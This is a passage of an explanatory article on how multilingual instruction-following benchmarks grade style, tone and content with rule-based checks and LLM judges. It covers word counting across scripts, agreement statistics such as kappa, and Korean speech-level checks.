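# Grading style, tone and content in multilingual evaluation: rule-based checks and LLM judges

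## What is graded: style, tone and content instructions in several languages

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and instruction following is their ability to produce text that meets the requirements in a user's request. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a method for deciding whether each response complied. A computer can easily check some requirements, such as word count, and will get the same result every time. When a requirement concerns how a text sounds or what it means, researchers usually have a second language model judge the response. Grading is harder across many languages because politeness and humour take different forms in Swedish, Korean and Zulu, and because language models have trained on far more text in some languages than in others.

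Suppose someone asks a chatbot to analyse the ageing of the world's population in no more than 150 words, in a sarcastic tone, with at least three famous quotations. Each of those requirements is a constraint. The word limit is the easy one: a short program splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the total with 150. A program like this, which decides by fixed tests on the text and consults no model, is a rule-based check. (Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so even here the program needs another unit for them.)

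A rule-based check has almost no way to detect sarcasm, because the same words, such as "How wonderful that we shall all live to a hundred", may be sarcastic in one response and sincere in another. Evaluators therefore give the request and the response to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade another model's output.

A simple rule can check only part of the instruction about quotations. A program can count pairs of quotation marks and compare the total with three, but people also put quotation marks around book titles and words they distrust, and a model can invent a saying and attribute it to Churchill. The program would first have to recognise which quotations are real famous sayings, and no simple rule can do that.

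### Programs for some constraints, models for others

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the first widely used instruction-following benchmark. It covers 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, and the paper gives "write with a funny tone" as an example of a request with no clear standard for judging it. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also covers such requests, with style constraints on tone, sentiment and formality. GPT-4 grades these and other open-ended constraints, including content constraints, while programs grade the closed-ended ones.

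Recent benchmarks keep the same division. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates 2,132 format constraints, which programs check, from 10,003 yes/no items on matters such as tone, audience and persona, most of which an LLM judge grades. Programs grade about a fifth of those items (2,044) because they only require checks such as a word count or a search for a required phrase. Xu, Chen and colleagues recommend using programs for format, where the verdict never varies, and the judge for the rest.

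Some constraints don't fit a single type. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges on English text, sorts 653 constraints by the kind of judgment each one requires. A "numeric" constraint requires a count, and a "style" constraint requires a match with a tone, voice, register or persona. Human annotators found that 64 of the 653 (9.8%) needed more than one kind of checking, as a request for three jokes plausibly would.

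The meaning of "content" varies particularly widely between benchmarks. Lee and colleagues use it for whether the response is the right sort of document, such as a summary or an itinerary, and put the presence of particular elements under "component". Jiang and colleagues use it for restrictions on subject matter, as when a user wants five Chinese films released before 1990. In the benchmark described next, it covers jokes, quotations and famous people. Readers therefore can't compare "content" scores from different benchmarks without checking which instructions each one grades.

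### MaXIFE: 47 instructions in 23 languages

*MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest multilingual example of the mixed approach. The researchers surveyed 31 people about what they use language models for and how they phrase their requirements. They used the answers, along with similar questions generated by two language models, to build a set of 795 everyday questions (such as "Should I wear blue or red tomorrow?") and 47 types of instruction. Each question carries one to three instructions, 1,667 in all. Every question appears in all 23 languages, which makes 18,285 prompts.

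Programs grade 32 of the 47 instruction types. These 32 cover keywords, length, format, repetition, punctuation, citations and emoji. The programs use formulas that often give partial credit and sometimes vary by language. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grades the other 15 types.

| Category | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|
| Style (5) | formal language; informal language; at least three technical terms from one field; a poetic style with rhyme; a formal letter |
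| Tone (5) | humorous; positive; negative; sarcastic; angry |
| Content (3) | at least three jokes; at least three famous sayings; a relevant prominent figure and their achievements |
| Language switching (2) | at least three languages in one response; the response repeated in a second language |

The instructions are blunt, such as "The tone of your response must be sarcastic or ironic" or "Your response must include at least three jokes". The paper's main text lists the categories graded by LLM judges as "marks", "style", "tone" and "language_switch". "Marks" is a slip for "content", because the same passage lists punctuation marks among the categories checked by programs, and the appendix prints judge prompts for the content instructions about jokes, sayings and prominent figures.

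Four of the 15 instructions include the number three, one each for technical terms, jokes, sayings and languages. To check them, a grader must recognize the items and then count them. The need for an LLM judge is most debatable for languages. Liu and colleagues argue that fixed rules could not cover every possible combination, but IFEval already uses a program to check whether an entire response is in a given language, and running a language detector on each sentence might work fairly well for three. Whether an instruction is checked by rules or by an LLM judge depends partly on how much code the designers are willing to write.

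The design limits the results in two ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the five models tested, so it graded its own responses as well as those of the other models. All five models also date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, though the division of work between rule-based checks and the LLM judge is less dated.

Liu and colleagues report two totals. Every instruction receives a score between 0 and 1, and the judge can give only 0, 0.7 or 1. The Loose Score is the average of these scores. The Strict Score is the average after changing every score below 1 to 0. Four instructions with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give a Loose Score of 50% and a Strict Score of 25%. A model whose every response is slightly off in tone, earning 0.7 each time, would have a Loose Score of 70% and a Strict Score of 0%.

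IFEval uses "strict" and "loose" differently. Its strict score applies the check to the unaltered response. Its loose score also checks copies with the bold and italic markers stripped out or the first or last line removed, and passes the response if any version complies. A response that opens with "Sure, here it is:" can therefore still pass. IFEval's loose score gives no partial credit, so the two benchmarks' loose scores are not comparable.

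Both of MaXIFE's totals also combine results from rule-based programs with scores from an LLM judge. A low total in Telugu could come from failed sarcasm or misplaced semicolons, and only the breakdown by category shows which. According to Liu and colleagues, models did well on style and tone across languages and worse on punctuation marks and repetition, with punctuation especially hard in scripts such as Telugu's. In these results, the models' weaknesses were mostly in categories that programs grade. The high scores for style and tone are good evidence of the models' ability only if the judge graded accurately.

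### What changes with the language

The choice of grader depends partly on the language, as formality shows. Linguists call a text's degree of formality or politeness towards its reader its register. In English, register depends on many small choices, such as "children" or "kids" and "do not" or "don't", so there is no single feature to test. French has a more visible marker, because a writer who addresses the reader must choose between the familiar *tu* and the polite *vous*. Korean goes further and marks politeness in its verb endings; registers marked this way in grammar are called speech levels.

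In languages whose grammar marks register, a program can check for those markers. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for French, Spanish and Japanese that uses only programmatic checks, does this. One of its French instructions asks for the informal form of address, and a function checks whether the response complied. This covers only part of what people mean by informality, since a response can use *tu* and still be very stiff, but it needs no judge. MaXIFE sends its formal and informal instructions to the judge in all 23 languages, including those where a rule could have partly relied on grammar.

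Translation can also change what a response has to do. Native speakers translated MaXIFE's 47 instructions by hand and others reviewed them, but small shifts in meaning remained. The English instruction for humour requires a tone that is "humorous or light-hearted". The Malay version has *lucu atau tenang hati*, which is closer to "funny or calm", so a calm answer with no humour would satisfy it. The three jokes became three funny things in Malay and three funny stories in Zulu. A judge that applies the English idea of a joke may mark down a Malay response that correctly followed the Malay instruction. Liu and colleagues concede that subtle deviations may remain in languages with very little available text, such as Quechua, but Malay is not one of those languages.

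How much text and tooling exists for a language is its resource level, and most multilingual studies sort their results by it. Liu and colleagues use three tiers:

- **High:** Swedish, Portuguese, English, French, Italian, Chinese and Japanese
- **Medium:** Filipino, Romanian, Indonesian, Malay, Turkish, Korean, Bengali and Hindi
- **Low:** Kyrgyz, Armenian, Georgian, Malagasy, Zulu, Tamil, Telugu and Quechua

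Each language's tier is based on its number of speakers, its presence online, the state of its language technology and how far it can borrow from related languages, with adjustments made after consulting linguists and native speakers. The number of speakers clearly did not decide the tier alone, since Swedish, with about 10 million, is in the top tier and Telugu, with about 80 million, is in the bottom one. The boundaries involve judgment, and another team could reasonably draw them elsewhere.

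### One response or two

The two main forms of judging are pointwise, where the judge gives a single response a score or verdict, and pairwise, where it picks the better of two responses to the same request. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes both but studies only pairwise judging. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which investigates how the language of a text influences the judge, does the same and also mentions a listwise form. Researchers use pairwise verdicts to compare models automatically and to train new ones on a judge's preferences.

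Compliance with an instruction should be judged pointwise, meaning one response at a time. If a user asks for sarcasm and neither of two responses is sarcastic, a pairwise judge will still name a winner. MaXIFE and ComplexIF both judge pointwise, perhaps for this reason. A bias found in pairwise judging may not carry over to pointwise judging. For example, a judge that prefers the English text when it sees English and Korean side by side may or may not be biased against the Korean text when scoring that text alone.

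### Measuring agreement between graders

Researchers test whether a judge can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with those of people or other judges. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. But raw agreement tends to be high whenever nearly every response passes, as often happens with style and tone instructions. For example, GPT-4o's English responses scored above 95% on MaXIFE's style, tone and content instructions.

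Kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two graders got beyond the agreement that chance would have produced, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random.

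If two graders each pass 95% of responses independently, both pass the same response 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. If they actually agree on 95% of responses, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Kappa is this low because the graders often disagree about which responses fail. Out of 1,000 responses, each grader fails 50 and they disagree on 50, so both fail only 25. When one grader fails a response, the other also fails it only half the time. If each grader had passed half of the responses, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

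Xu and colleagues had three LLM judges grade the same responses and found that any two agreed on 94–96% of items. Each judge passed about 90% of items, so much of this agreement could arise by chance, and kappa was only 0.53–0.64. (A pass rate of exactly 90% would give a kappa of 0.67–0.78; the published values fit a pass rate a few points higher.) The three judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, presumably because errors average out over thousands of items. A judge may therefore be good enough for comparing how well two models follow instructions but still be unreliable on whether a particular response was sarcastic.

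Plain accuracy against human labels has the same flaw. In MCJudgeBench, human annotators labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A grader that always answered "yes" would be right on 85% of them and have a kappa of zero. Lee and colleagues ran eleven judge configurations, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three beat that 85%, and the best reached 85.8%. The real judges catch failures that the automatic "yes" would miss, but they also mark down some good responses, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them from a grader that always answers "yes".

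Kappa also has a weakness when failures are rare, because it then depends on very few responses. If two graders each pass 95 of the same 100 responses, kappa is 0.58 when they disagree on four responses and 0.37 when they disagree on six. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 instructions in each of English, Malay and Zulu to compare their judge with human raters. A sample of that size can test how well a judge detects failures only if it contains a good number of actual failures.

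## What rules can check, and where they break across languages

A rule-based check gives the same result every time it runs on the same text, so evaluators seldom compare it with human raters the way they do an LLM judge, but that result can be consistently wrong. Even to check for "no more than 100 words", programmers must decide what counts as a word and how heavily to penalize an overrun, and they have usually made those decisions with English in mind.

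### How a rule produces a score

Many of the rule-based checks in MaXIFE give partial credit. For a word limit, Liu and colleagues use this formula:

score = max(0, 1 − 20R²), where R = (W − M) / M

W is the number of words in the response and M is the maximum allowed, so R is the overrun as a share of the limit. A response within the limit scores 1. With 120 words against a limit of 100, R is 0.2, R² is 0.04 and the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Squaring R penalizes small overruns lightly and large ones heavily. At the same limit, a response of 105 words scores 0.95, one of 110 words scores 0.8 and one of 123 words scores 0. The benchmark's Strict Score gives no partial credit, so a response of 101 words scores the same as one of 500.

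The same formula applies to an instruction to write between 100 and 200 words, with R as the distance from the nearer boundary divided by that boundary. A response of 80 words therefore scores 0.2 and one of 220 words scores 0.8, though both miss by 20 words.

The keyword score is max(0, 1 − 0.1D²), where D is the difference between the required and actual number of uses. A response with four uses of "cat" instead of exactly three scores 0.9. D isn't scaled to the target, which produces odd results when the target is small. If the instruction is to use "cat" at least once and the response never does, D is 1 and the response still scores 0.9.

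The check that every sentence ends with a semicolon has a similar gap. It subtracts 0.03 times the square of the number of wrong endings, so a three-sentence response without a single semicolon scores 0.73, while a ten-sentence response with four correct endings scores 0. Liu and colleagues closed this gap in some other checks. For example, when the instruction is to replace all punctuation with exclamation marks, a response with no exclamation marks scores 0.

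One of their worked examples also contradicts its own rule. It scores the title "This Title Is Too Long" at about 0.46 against a five-word limit, although the title has exactly five words and should score 1. If the program contained the same error, it would repeat it on every response, so it is worth testing any new check on a few texts whose correct scores are known.

A lenient formula does limited harm to a comparison between languages if it is equally lenient in all of them. Bigger errors arise when the count that goes into the formula measures different things in different languages.

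### Words, punctuation, numerals and keywords

Liu and colleagues sort languages into three groups for measuring length. The program counts words in English, French, Malay and other languages that separate words with spaces, and characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It uses methods written for their scripts for languages such as Tamil, Telugu and Hindi.

Counting characters suits Chinese, where people normally state the length of a text that way. But many Chinese words take two characters, so a limit of 100 characters leaves room for less content than a limit of 100 words in English. If the number stays the same in every language, the task is harder in Chinese.

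Korean puts spaces between words, unlike the other languages in its group. The sentence 내일은 비가 옵니다 ("It will rain tomorrow") has three words and eight characters. Counting characters is fair only if the Korean instruction also states its limit in characters. If a user asks for at most 100 words and the checker counts characters instead, a response with the same ratio of characters to words would reach the limit after about 38 words.

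Length checks also need a rule for counting digits. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese and English benchmark for models that also process images, counts an unbroken run of digits as one unit. 2026年 ("the year 2026") therefore has a length of two, while a plain character count gives five.

Hindi separates words with spaces, but common tools can still miscount them. Python's standard pattern for finding words does not treat Hindi vowel signs as parts of words, so it breaks हिन्दी, the word for "Hindi", into three pieces. Hindi sentences commonly end with a vertical bar (।), so a program that looks only for full stops would count four such sentences as one. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a version of IFEval for 14 languages of the Indian subcontinent, adds a software library designed for these scripts to split text into sentences and words.

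Punctuation checks have to recognise several forms of the same mark. Chinese uses a wide comma (，) and a separate mark between list items (、), and neither is the same character as the English comma. If a program searches only for the English comma, a Chinese response full of commas passes a rule that forbids them. French uses « » for quotation marks and German often uses „ “, so a program that recognises only English quotation marks would fail a French response that correctly put its whole text in quotes. An incomplete list of symbols therefore raises scores on prohibitions and lowers them on requirements, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

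Numerals vary in the same way. Bengali has its own digits (১, ২, ৩), so a check that looks for 1, 2 and 3 would miss a correctly numbered Bengali list. Liu and colleagues allow for this. Hindi can need the same treatment. In one machine translation that Jayakumar and colleagues print, the year 2000 became २००० and the 8 in "8 times" became ८.

Keywords are harder, because many languages change the form of a word according to its role in the sentence. Liu and colleagues use four methods of matching:

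- **Plural forms**, for languages such as English, French and Italian, so that "cats" counts as "cat"
- **Repetition**, for Malay, Filipino and Indonesian. The Malay for "books" is *buku-buku*, and a simple search for *buku* ("book") would count it twice
- **Changing suffixes**, for languages such as Bengali and Hindi
- **Other languages**, with no pattern specified

Mistakes seem most likely in the last group. Zulu changes the start of a noun to make it plural, so *umuntu* ("person") becomes *abantu* ("people"), and a program that looks for different endings would not connect the two.

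Translating a prompt can break its keyword instruction. One IFEval prompt asks for a funny haiku containing both "mom" and "mother". Jayakumar and colleagues found that both words became माँ in Hindi, so the translated prompt required the same word twice. To avoid this, they translated the keywords first, checked for duplicates, asked a language model for alternatives, inserted the results into the English prompt and then translated the rest. Native speakers still had to correct some of the 200 keywords in every language, from 5 in Malayalam and Urdu to 58 in Nepali and 61 in Sanskrit.

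Jayakumar and colleagues found that models were good at avoiding forbidden keywords and much worse at including required ones. They suggest that models struggle to produce the exact form of a word, but the checker may be partly responsible. A program that recognises only one form of each keyword would create this gap on its own, because it would wrongly fail responses that inflect a required keyword and wrongly pass those that inflect a forbidden one. The changes they describe to the checking code concern splitting text into words and sentences, so this explanation remains open.

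Some ambiguities have little to do with translation. Dussolle and colleagues cite a Spanish response that could contain at most five accented words. It has six if the repeated *cómo* counts twice and five if it counts once. They marked it as a failure, which is reasonable, but the instruction allows either count, and a user might well have accepted the response.

In a results table, all of these errors look like mistakes by the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss features of particular languages and bias the scores slightly. If a model scores badly on Telugu punctuation, it would help to have a Telugu speaker read some of the responses marked as failures before attributing them to the model.

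### Dropping, rewriting and adding checks

Some English checks have no equivalent in some other languages. An instruction to write entirely in capital letters cannot apply to Japanese, Hindi or Chinese, whose scripts have no capital letters. Benchmark designers have dealt with this in four ways, and each affects what the scores mean.

For Japanese, Dussolle and colleagues dropped four of IFEval's 25 instruction types: the word count and the three that involve letter case. They added 12 others, including a character limit and several rules about which Japanese scripts to use. For Spanish and French, they kept all 25 and added five for each language.

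Jayakumar and colleagues kept the checks on capitals and added "Respond in English." to the start of those prompts. The program can then check the capitals, but a model that receives a Hindi prompt now has to switch languages before it can show whether it follows the instruction. In Hindi, the average gap between scores on English and translated prompts was 0.28 for these instructions, compared with 0.11–0.16 for the other kinds. Some responses were in English with the wrong capitals, while others continued in the language of the prompt and so didn't show whether the model could handle capitals. Overall, the team kept 490 of IFEval's 541 prompts.

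A stricter approach is to keep only the rules that work in every language. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, studied which instruction a model obeys when two sources with different levels of authority conflict. They needed the same rules in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese, so they removed every instruction that depended on English word forms, letter case or patterns in the alphabet. They also rewrote the checks on commas and quotation marks to follow each language's conventions.

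Xiao and colleagues instead label every constraint as English-only, Chinese-only or suitable for both. The prompt generator can select only constraints that fit the response language, and separate programs check the English and Chinese versions.

Moon and colleagues' method is the best of the four for comparing languages, because it applies the same test to every language. But it also leaves out whatever is specific to each language, which may be where models are weakest. In the tests by Dussolle and colleagues, the ten instructions with the lowest scores were each specific to one language. Eight models never used the Spanish letter ñ the required number of times, and they avoided Japanese katakana in only 14.3% of attempts.

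These language-specific tests can be artificial. One French prompt asks which hormone declines during the menopause and forbids the letter œ. GPT-4o failed because it answered *œstrogène*, the usual French spelling of "oestrogen". Dussolle and colleagues accept that some of their instructions are unnatural but defend them as a way to find what models still can't do. Two of their checks have more to do with ordinary writing style. One is the check on informal address in French, and the other requires every sentence of a Japanese response to have the same ending.

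### Korean speech levels

Korean verb endings offer the best opportunity to check style by rule. The language traditionally has six speech levels, of which three are common in modern conversation:

| Level | Typical use | "It is raining" | "Is it raining?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | close friends and family | 비가 와 (*biga wa*) | 비가 와? (*biga wa?*) |
| *Haeyo* | everyday politeness | 비가 와요 (*biga wayo*) | 비가 와요? (*biga wayo?*) |
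| *Hapsyo* | formal politeness | 비가 옵니다 (*biga omnida*) | 비가 옵니까? (*biga omnikka?*) |

The facts are the same in each row, and only the relationship with the listener changes. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a project by the Korean university KAIST and BMW, evaluated assistants that talk to drivers. A manufacturer may want its cars to use one speech level consistently, and a sudden switch to *hae* would sound far too familiar.

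The researchers first asked LLM judges to decide whether a response kept to the assigned level. The judges often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*, since both are polite. The team then put a rule in front of them:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, splits the response into sentences.
2. A program compares the end of each sentence with a list of typical endings for each level.
3. If any sentence has an ending that belongs to another level and not to the assigned one, the response fails immediately.
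4. If no sentence fails, three LLM judges decide whether the whole response keeps to the assigned level, and the majority verdict counts.

Even before the judges take over, the procedure relies on a language model to do the splitting. If the model divides a sentence wrongly, the program could check the wrong ending.

The researchers compared the verdicts with labels decided by majority vote after three native speakers graded each response. The sample had 101 responses for *hae*, 96 for *haeyo* and 54 for *hapsyo*. Raw agreement with these labels, averaged over eight candidate judges and the three levels, rose from 0.69 with the judges alone to 0.94 with the added check.

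That average includes several weak judges that the team did not adopt. For the three it chose, agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.94:

| Judge | *Hae* | *Haeyo* | *Hapsyo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.75 → 0.93 | 0.48 → 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.87 |

The largest change is GPT-5 mini's on *hapsyo*. On its own, it agreed with the human label less than half the time. Answering "no" every time would have agreed more often, because 33 of the 54 responses were not in *hapsyo*.

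Three of the rejected candidates did even worse, with agreement of 0.39 each. A judge that always answered "yes" would get the same score, because the other 21 of the 54 responses were in *hapsyo*. When the program checked the endings first, all three candidates reached 1.00. If they were accepting everything, the program made every correct rejection by itself. DeepSeek's 0.87 would then mean that it rejected about seven good responses that the program had rightly passed. For *hapsyo*, at least in this sample, checking the endings alone may have worked better than also using a judge.

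The gains are less certain for *hae*. Jeong and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the difference between the number of verdicts that improved and the number that got worse. The gain on *haeyo* was statistically significant for all three chosen judges, but the gain on *hae* was significant only for GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's gain on *hapsyo* was also not significant.

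There are also reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores. The human raters agreed very well on *hae* (kappa 0.95), but less well on *haeyo* (0.80) and *hapsyo* (0.65). All three raters gave the same verdict on 98 of the 101 *hae* responses, but on only 40 of the 54 *hapsyo* responses. A score of 1.00 therefore means that the system matched the majority every time, including on the 14 *hapsyo* responses where one rater disagreed. With no errors in 54 attempts, the true error rate could still be around 5%. The team also added the check after seeing what the judges got wrong during calibration and reports the improvement on that same calibration sample, so the gain on new responses could be smaller.

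### What the endings cannot show

Jeong and colleagues list *-eo*, *-hae*, *-ya*, *-da* and *-kka* as typical endings for *hae*, *-yo* for *haeyo*, and *-o*, *-da* and *-kka* for *hapsyo*. The lists for *hae*, the most casual of the three levels, and *hapsyo*, the most formal, therefore share *-da* and *-kka*. If the assigned level is *hae* and the assistant says *biga omnida*, the program accepts the sentence because it ends in *-da*. The mismatch would be obvious to a Korean listener. The judges have to catch it, and their prompt includes an instruction to reject *-nida* in a *hae* response.

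The same overlap lets through the plain style that Korean newspapers and diaries use. *Biga onda* also means "it is raining" and ends in *-da*, so it passes the check for *hapsyo* even though it isn't polite. Searching for *-nida* would remove most of this confusion, but the plain form of "is not" is *anida*, which would still match. A check for *-yo* can also mislead, because a terse note such as *hwagin piryo* ("check required") matches only through the last syllable of the noun *piryo*.

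*Hapsyo* still gained the most from the check, because the judges' usual mistake was to accept *haeyo* in its place, and *-yo* appears only on the *haeyo* list. Jeong and colleagues describe the program as a filter for clear errors, which seems right. It can show that a response is at the wrong level, but a response that passes may still be wrong.

The filter is especially useful because the 11 models the team tested often mixed up the two polite levels when writing, and a judge with the same weakness would overlook many of these errors. The models' average compliance was 0.87 for *hae*, 0.66 for *hapsyo* and 0.55 for *haeyo*.

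Jeong and colleagues point out that very little of this transfers directly to other languages. Japanese is one of the closer cases. The check by Dussolle and colleagues for uniform sentence endings works in much the same way, and it also tests politeness when the required ending is a polite one such as *desu* or *masu*. The eight models complied in only 33.9% of attempts, though there were just seven prompts.

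### Formal and informal "you"

In French, a program can look for *tu*, *te* and *ton* as evidence of informal address and for *vous* and *votre* as evidence against it. The eight models tested by Dussolle and colleagues passed their check on informal address in 90.9% of attempts on 11 prompts, so this instruction is much easier for models to follow than keeping Japanese endings uniform.

Pronouns are not fully reliable evidence of formality. *Vous* is also the ordinary plural, so an informal message to two friends contains it. In a story, characters may call each other *vous* while the narrator calls the reader *tu*. Many responses never address the reader at all. That is a failure if the instruction was to speak directly to the user, as in this benchmark, but if the instruction was only to use informal language, the absence of pronouns doesn't show whether the response followed it.

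Other languages need different rules. The formal "you" in German is *Sie*, while *sie* with a small letter means "she" or "they". A rule can use the capital letter to tell them apart, except at the start of a sentence, where the first word is always capitalized. Spanish speakers usually leave the pronoun out, and the formal "you" takes the same verb form as "he" or "she", so *Tiene razón* can mean a polite "you are right" or "she is right". To tell which, a program would need to know whom the sentence is about.

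Checking is easier when the task is translation, because the content of the response is known in advance. Designers can write a formal and an informal translation of each sentence, mark the words that differ and search for those words in the model's output. The method fails if the output is worded differently, and there is no obvious way to apply it to open questions such as "Should I wear blue or red tomorrow?", where nobody can list the possible answers.

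### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a possible middle way between fixed rules and an LLM judge. It is usually a small model trained on examples that people have labelled, such as sentences marked formal or informal, and it returns a label or a probability for each new text. It can pick up combinations of clues that no programmer would think to list. Like a rule, a fixed classifier takes little compute to run and normally gives the same text the same score each time. Its designers can measure its errors on labelled examples held out of training.

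The labels are the main obstacle. A classifier for Zulu needs labeled Zulu examples, or at least a model that has learned enough Zulu to apply what it learned from other languages. Both are scarcest in the languages where graders most need help. A classifier may also learn patterns specific to its training text. One trained on emails could associate formality with greetings and long sentences, and misclassify a short but formal notice.

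Sentiment classifiers, which sort text into positive and negative, can also mistake a text's subject for its tone. MaXIFE's instruction concerns only tone, but an essay on population ageing will probably mention decline, illness and rising costs even if its author is cheerful about the future. A classifier trained on product reviews, where people mostly complain about things they dislike, could easily label such an essay negative.

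### Humour, sarcasm and optimism

A rule works when the quality it checks for nearly always comes with a visible feature that rarely appears otherwise. The Korean ending *-yo* comes close. Korean grammar requires an ending on every complete sentence, and that ending nearly always shows the speech level. No grammar requires speakers to mark jokes in a way that a program could rely on.

Writers sometimes signal that they are joking. English speakers add "haha", and Thai speakers type "555" because the Thai word for five sounds like "ha". These signs show that the writer is amused or wants to seem friendly, but anyone can add them to a sentence that isn't funny. A program could also look for typical joke openings such as "Why did the chicken", but it would accept a version with no punchline and reject most good jokes. Wordplay is even harder to check across languages, because a pun normally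 depends on two words that happen to sound alike in one language.

Sarcasm depends on the difference between a sentence's literal meaning and what its writer evidently thinks, and the sentence need not contain any sign of that difference. Exaggeration and rolling-eyes emoji are common hints, but dry sarcasm lacks them. If a program rewarded these hints, a model could raise its score by adding the emoji to a sincere answer.

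Optimism seems easier to check with a word list, because optimistic texts tend to use words such as "hope" and "bright". Such a list would get many easy cases right, but it would miss how words combine, even in short sentences. For example, "The worst is behind us" is optimistic, but "Our best days are behind us" is not.

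## How an LLM judge grades a style, tone or content instruction

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the user's instruction, the response and the grading criteria. A program then extracts a score or a yes/no decision from the judge's output. The prompt's wording can determine whether dry sarcasm counts, or whether a response with two good jokes gets any credit when the user asked for three.

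One question in MaXIFE is "Should I wear blue or red tomorrow?" Suppose the user also asks for a sarcastic tone and at least three jokes, and a chatbot replies, "Finally, a question worthy of a billion-dollar data centre. Wear red. If anyone asks why, say you consulted an expert, then wait for the applause." The reply is clearly sarcastic, but it has only two jokes, unless "Wear red" counts as a third because of its timing.

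### From prompt to score

Liu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of MaXIFE's 15 judge-graded instructions. The one for sarcasm tells the judge that it is a precise and impartial expert in multilingual evaluation. It then supplies the instruction and the response, and defines the three possible scores:

- **1:** the response uses irony, mockery or sarcasm, or its tone carries ridicule, belittlement or disdain
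- **0.7:** the response feels sarcastic overall, but perhaps not obviously
- **0:** the response shows no sign of sarcasm

The prompt ends with a warning not to choose 0.7 just because the case is unclear. Several of the 15 prompts also require a number with no explanation. That makes the output easy to process, but nobody can check afterwards why a response lost marks.

The reply about the red outfit would probably score 1 for sarcasm. A drier reply might score 0.7, which becomes 0 in the Strict Score. Many readers prefer dry sarcasm, so this rubric can give a lower score to the reply they would consider better.

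Some of the judge's prompts don't match the instructions being graded. One instruction requires at least three technical terms, but the judge's rubric describes a professional technical style and never mentions the number three. A response with no technical terms can earn 0.7. For famous sayings, the rubric allows a quotation from anyone relevant to the topic, famous or not, and doesn't require the quotation to be real. The rubric for formal language gives 0.7 to responses with "minor informal elements" and 0 to those that completely fail to be formal, so neither score fits a half-formal response.

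Judge prompts for translation or mathematics often include a reference answer. MaXIFE's prompts don't, which seems right for tone. A reply can be sarcastic about clothes in many ways, and a judge given one reference answer might mark down a reply for making different jokes.

The last step, extracting the verdict, can also fail. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found that a DeepSeek judge often wrote at length before giving its answer. If such a judge reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, the program may record an error instead. Evaluators should count these errors separately for each language, because dropping them could distort a comparison if they are more common in, say, Hindi than in English.

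### One score, a rubric or a checklist

MaXIFE's prompts are graded rubrics, with a description for each permitted score. A judge can also give the whole response a single number, or answer a requirement checklist. The reply about the red outfit might fare as follows:

| Method | What the judge decides | Plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | one number from 1 to 10 | 8 |
| Graded rubric | a defined level for each instruction | sarcasm 1, jokes 0.7 |
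| Requirement checklist | yes or no to each question | recommends a colour: yes; sarcastic: yes; three jokes: no |

A reader can't tell from the 8 that a joke is missing, because the judge might instead have found the reply funny but too short. Evaluators also have to choose a pass mark to turn the score into a verdict on compliance. If they pass anything above 5, this reply passes even though it has no joke.

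The rubric shows where the reply fails and gives partial credit, so the reply has a Loose Score of 85% and a Strict Score of 50%. But MaXIFE grades only the added instructions, so a sarcastic reply with three jokes would lose no points even if it mentioned neither colour. A checklist can include answering the original question as a separate requirement.

The checklist gives no credit for the two jokes in the response. It also doesn't define sarcasm, so answering "Is the tone sarcastic?" takes as much judgment as scoring sarcasm out of 10. A checklist mainly stops a judge from overlooking one requirement because the rest of the response is good, so it should help most with instructions that combine several requirements.

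### XIFBench: the same English questions for six languages

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest multilingual example of a checklist in *XIFBench*. They started with 93 ordinary requests, such as "Does the 5-second rule exist?" (the rule that dropped food is safe to eat if picked up quickly). They then used GPT-4o to propose extra constraints for each request and write five harder versions, with one to five added constraints. This produced 93 easy and 465 hard instructions, or 558 in all.

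The five categories of constraints are content, style, situation, format and numerical. Style covers the manner of writing, tone, emotion and rhetorical devices. For the 5-second rule, GPT-4o's suggestions included an academic style, a neutral tone, a sense of scepticism and metaphors for the movement of bacteria.

GPT-4o then broke each instruction into yes/no questions, each covering a single point stated explicitly in the instruction. For example, "Maintain a neutral but informative tone" becomes one question about whether the tone is neutral and another about whether it is informative. Two annotators checked the questions for 60 instructions. Nearly all the questions came directly from the instruction, but about four of the 60 checklists left out a requirement, which a model could then ignore without losing marks.

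Google Translate put the instructions into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The questions stayed in English. To grade a Hindi response, the judge (again GPT-4o) receives:

1. the Hindi instruction
2. the response
3. the original English instruction
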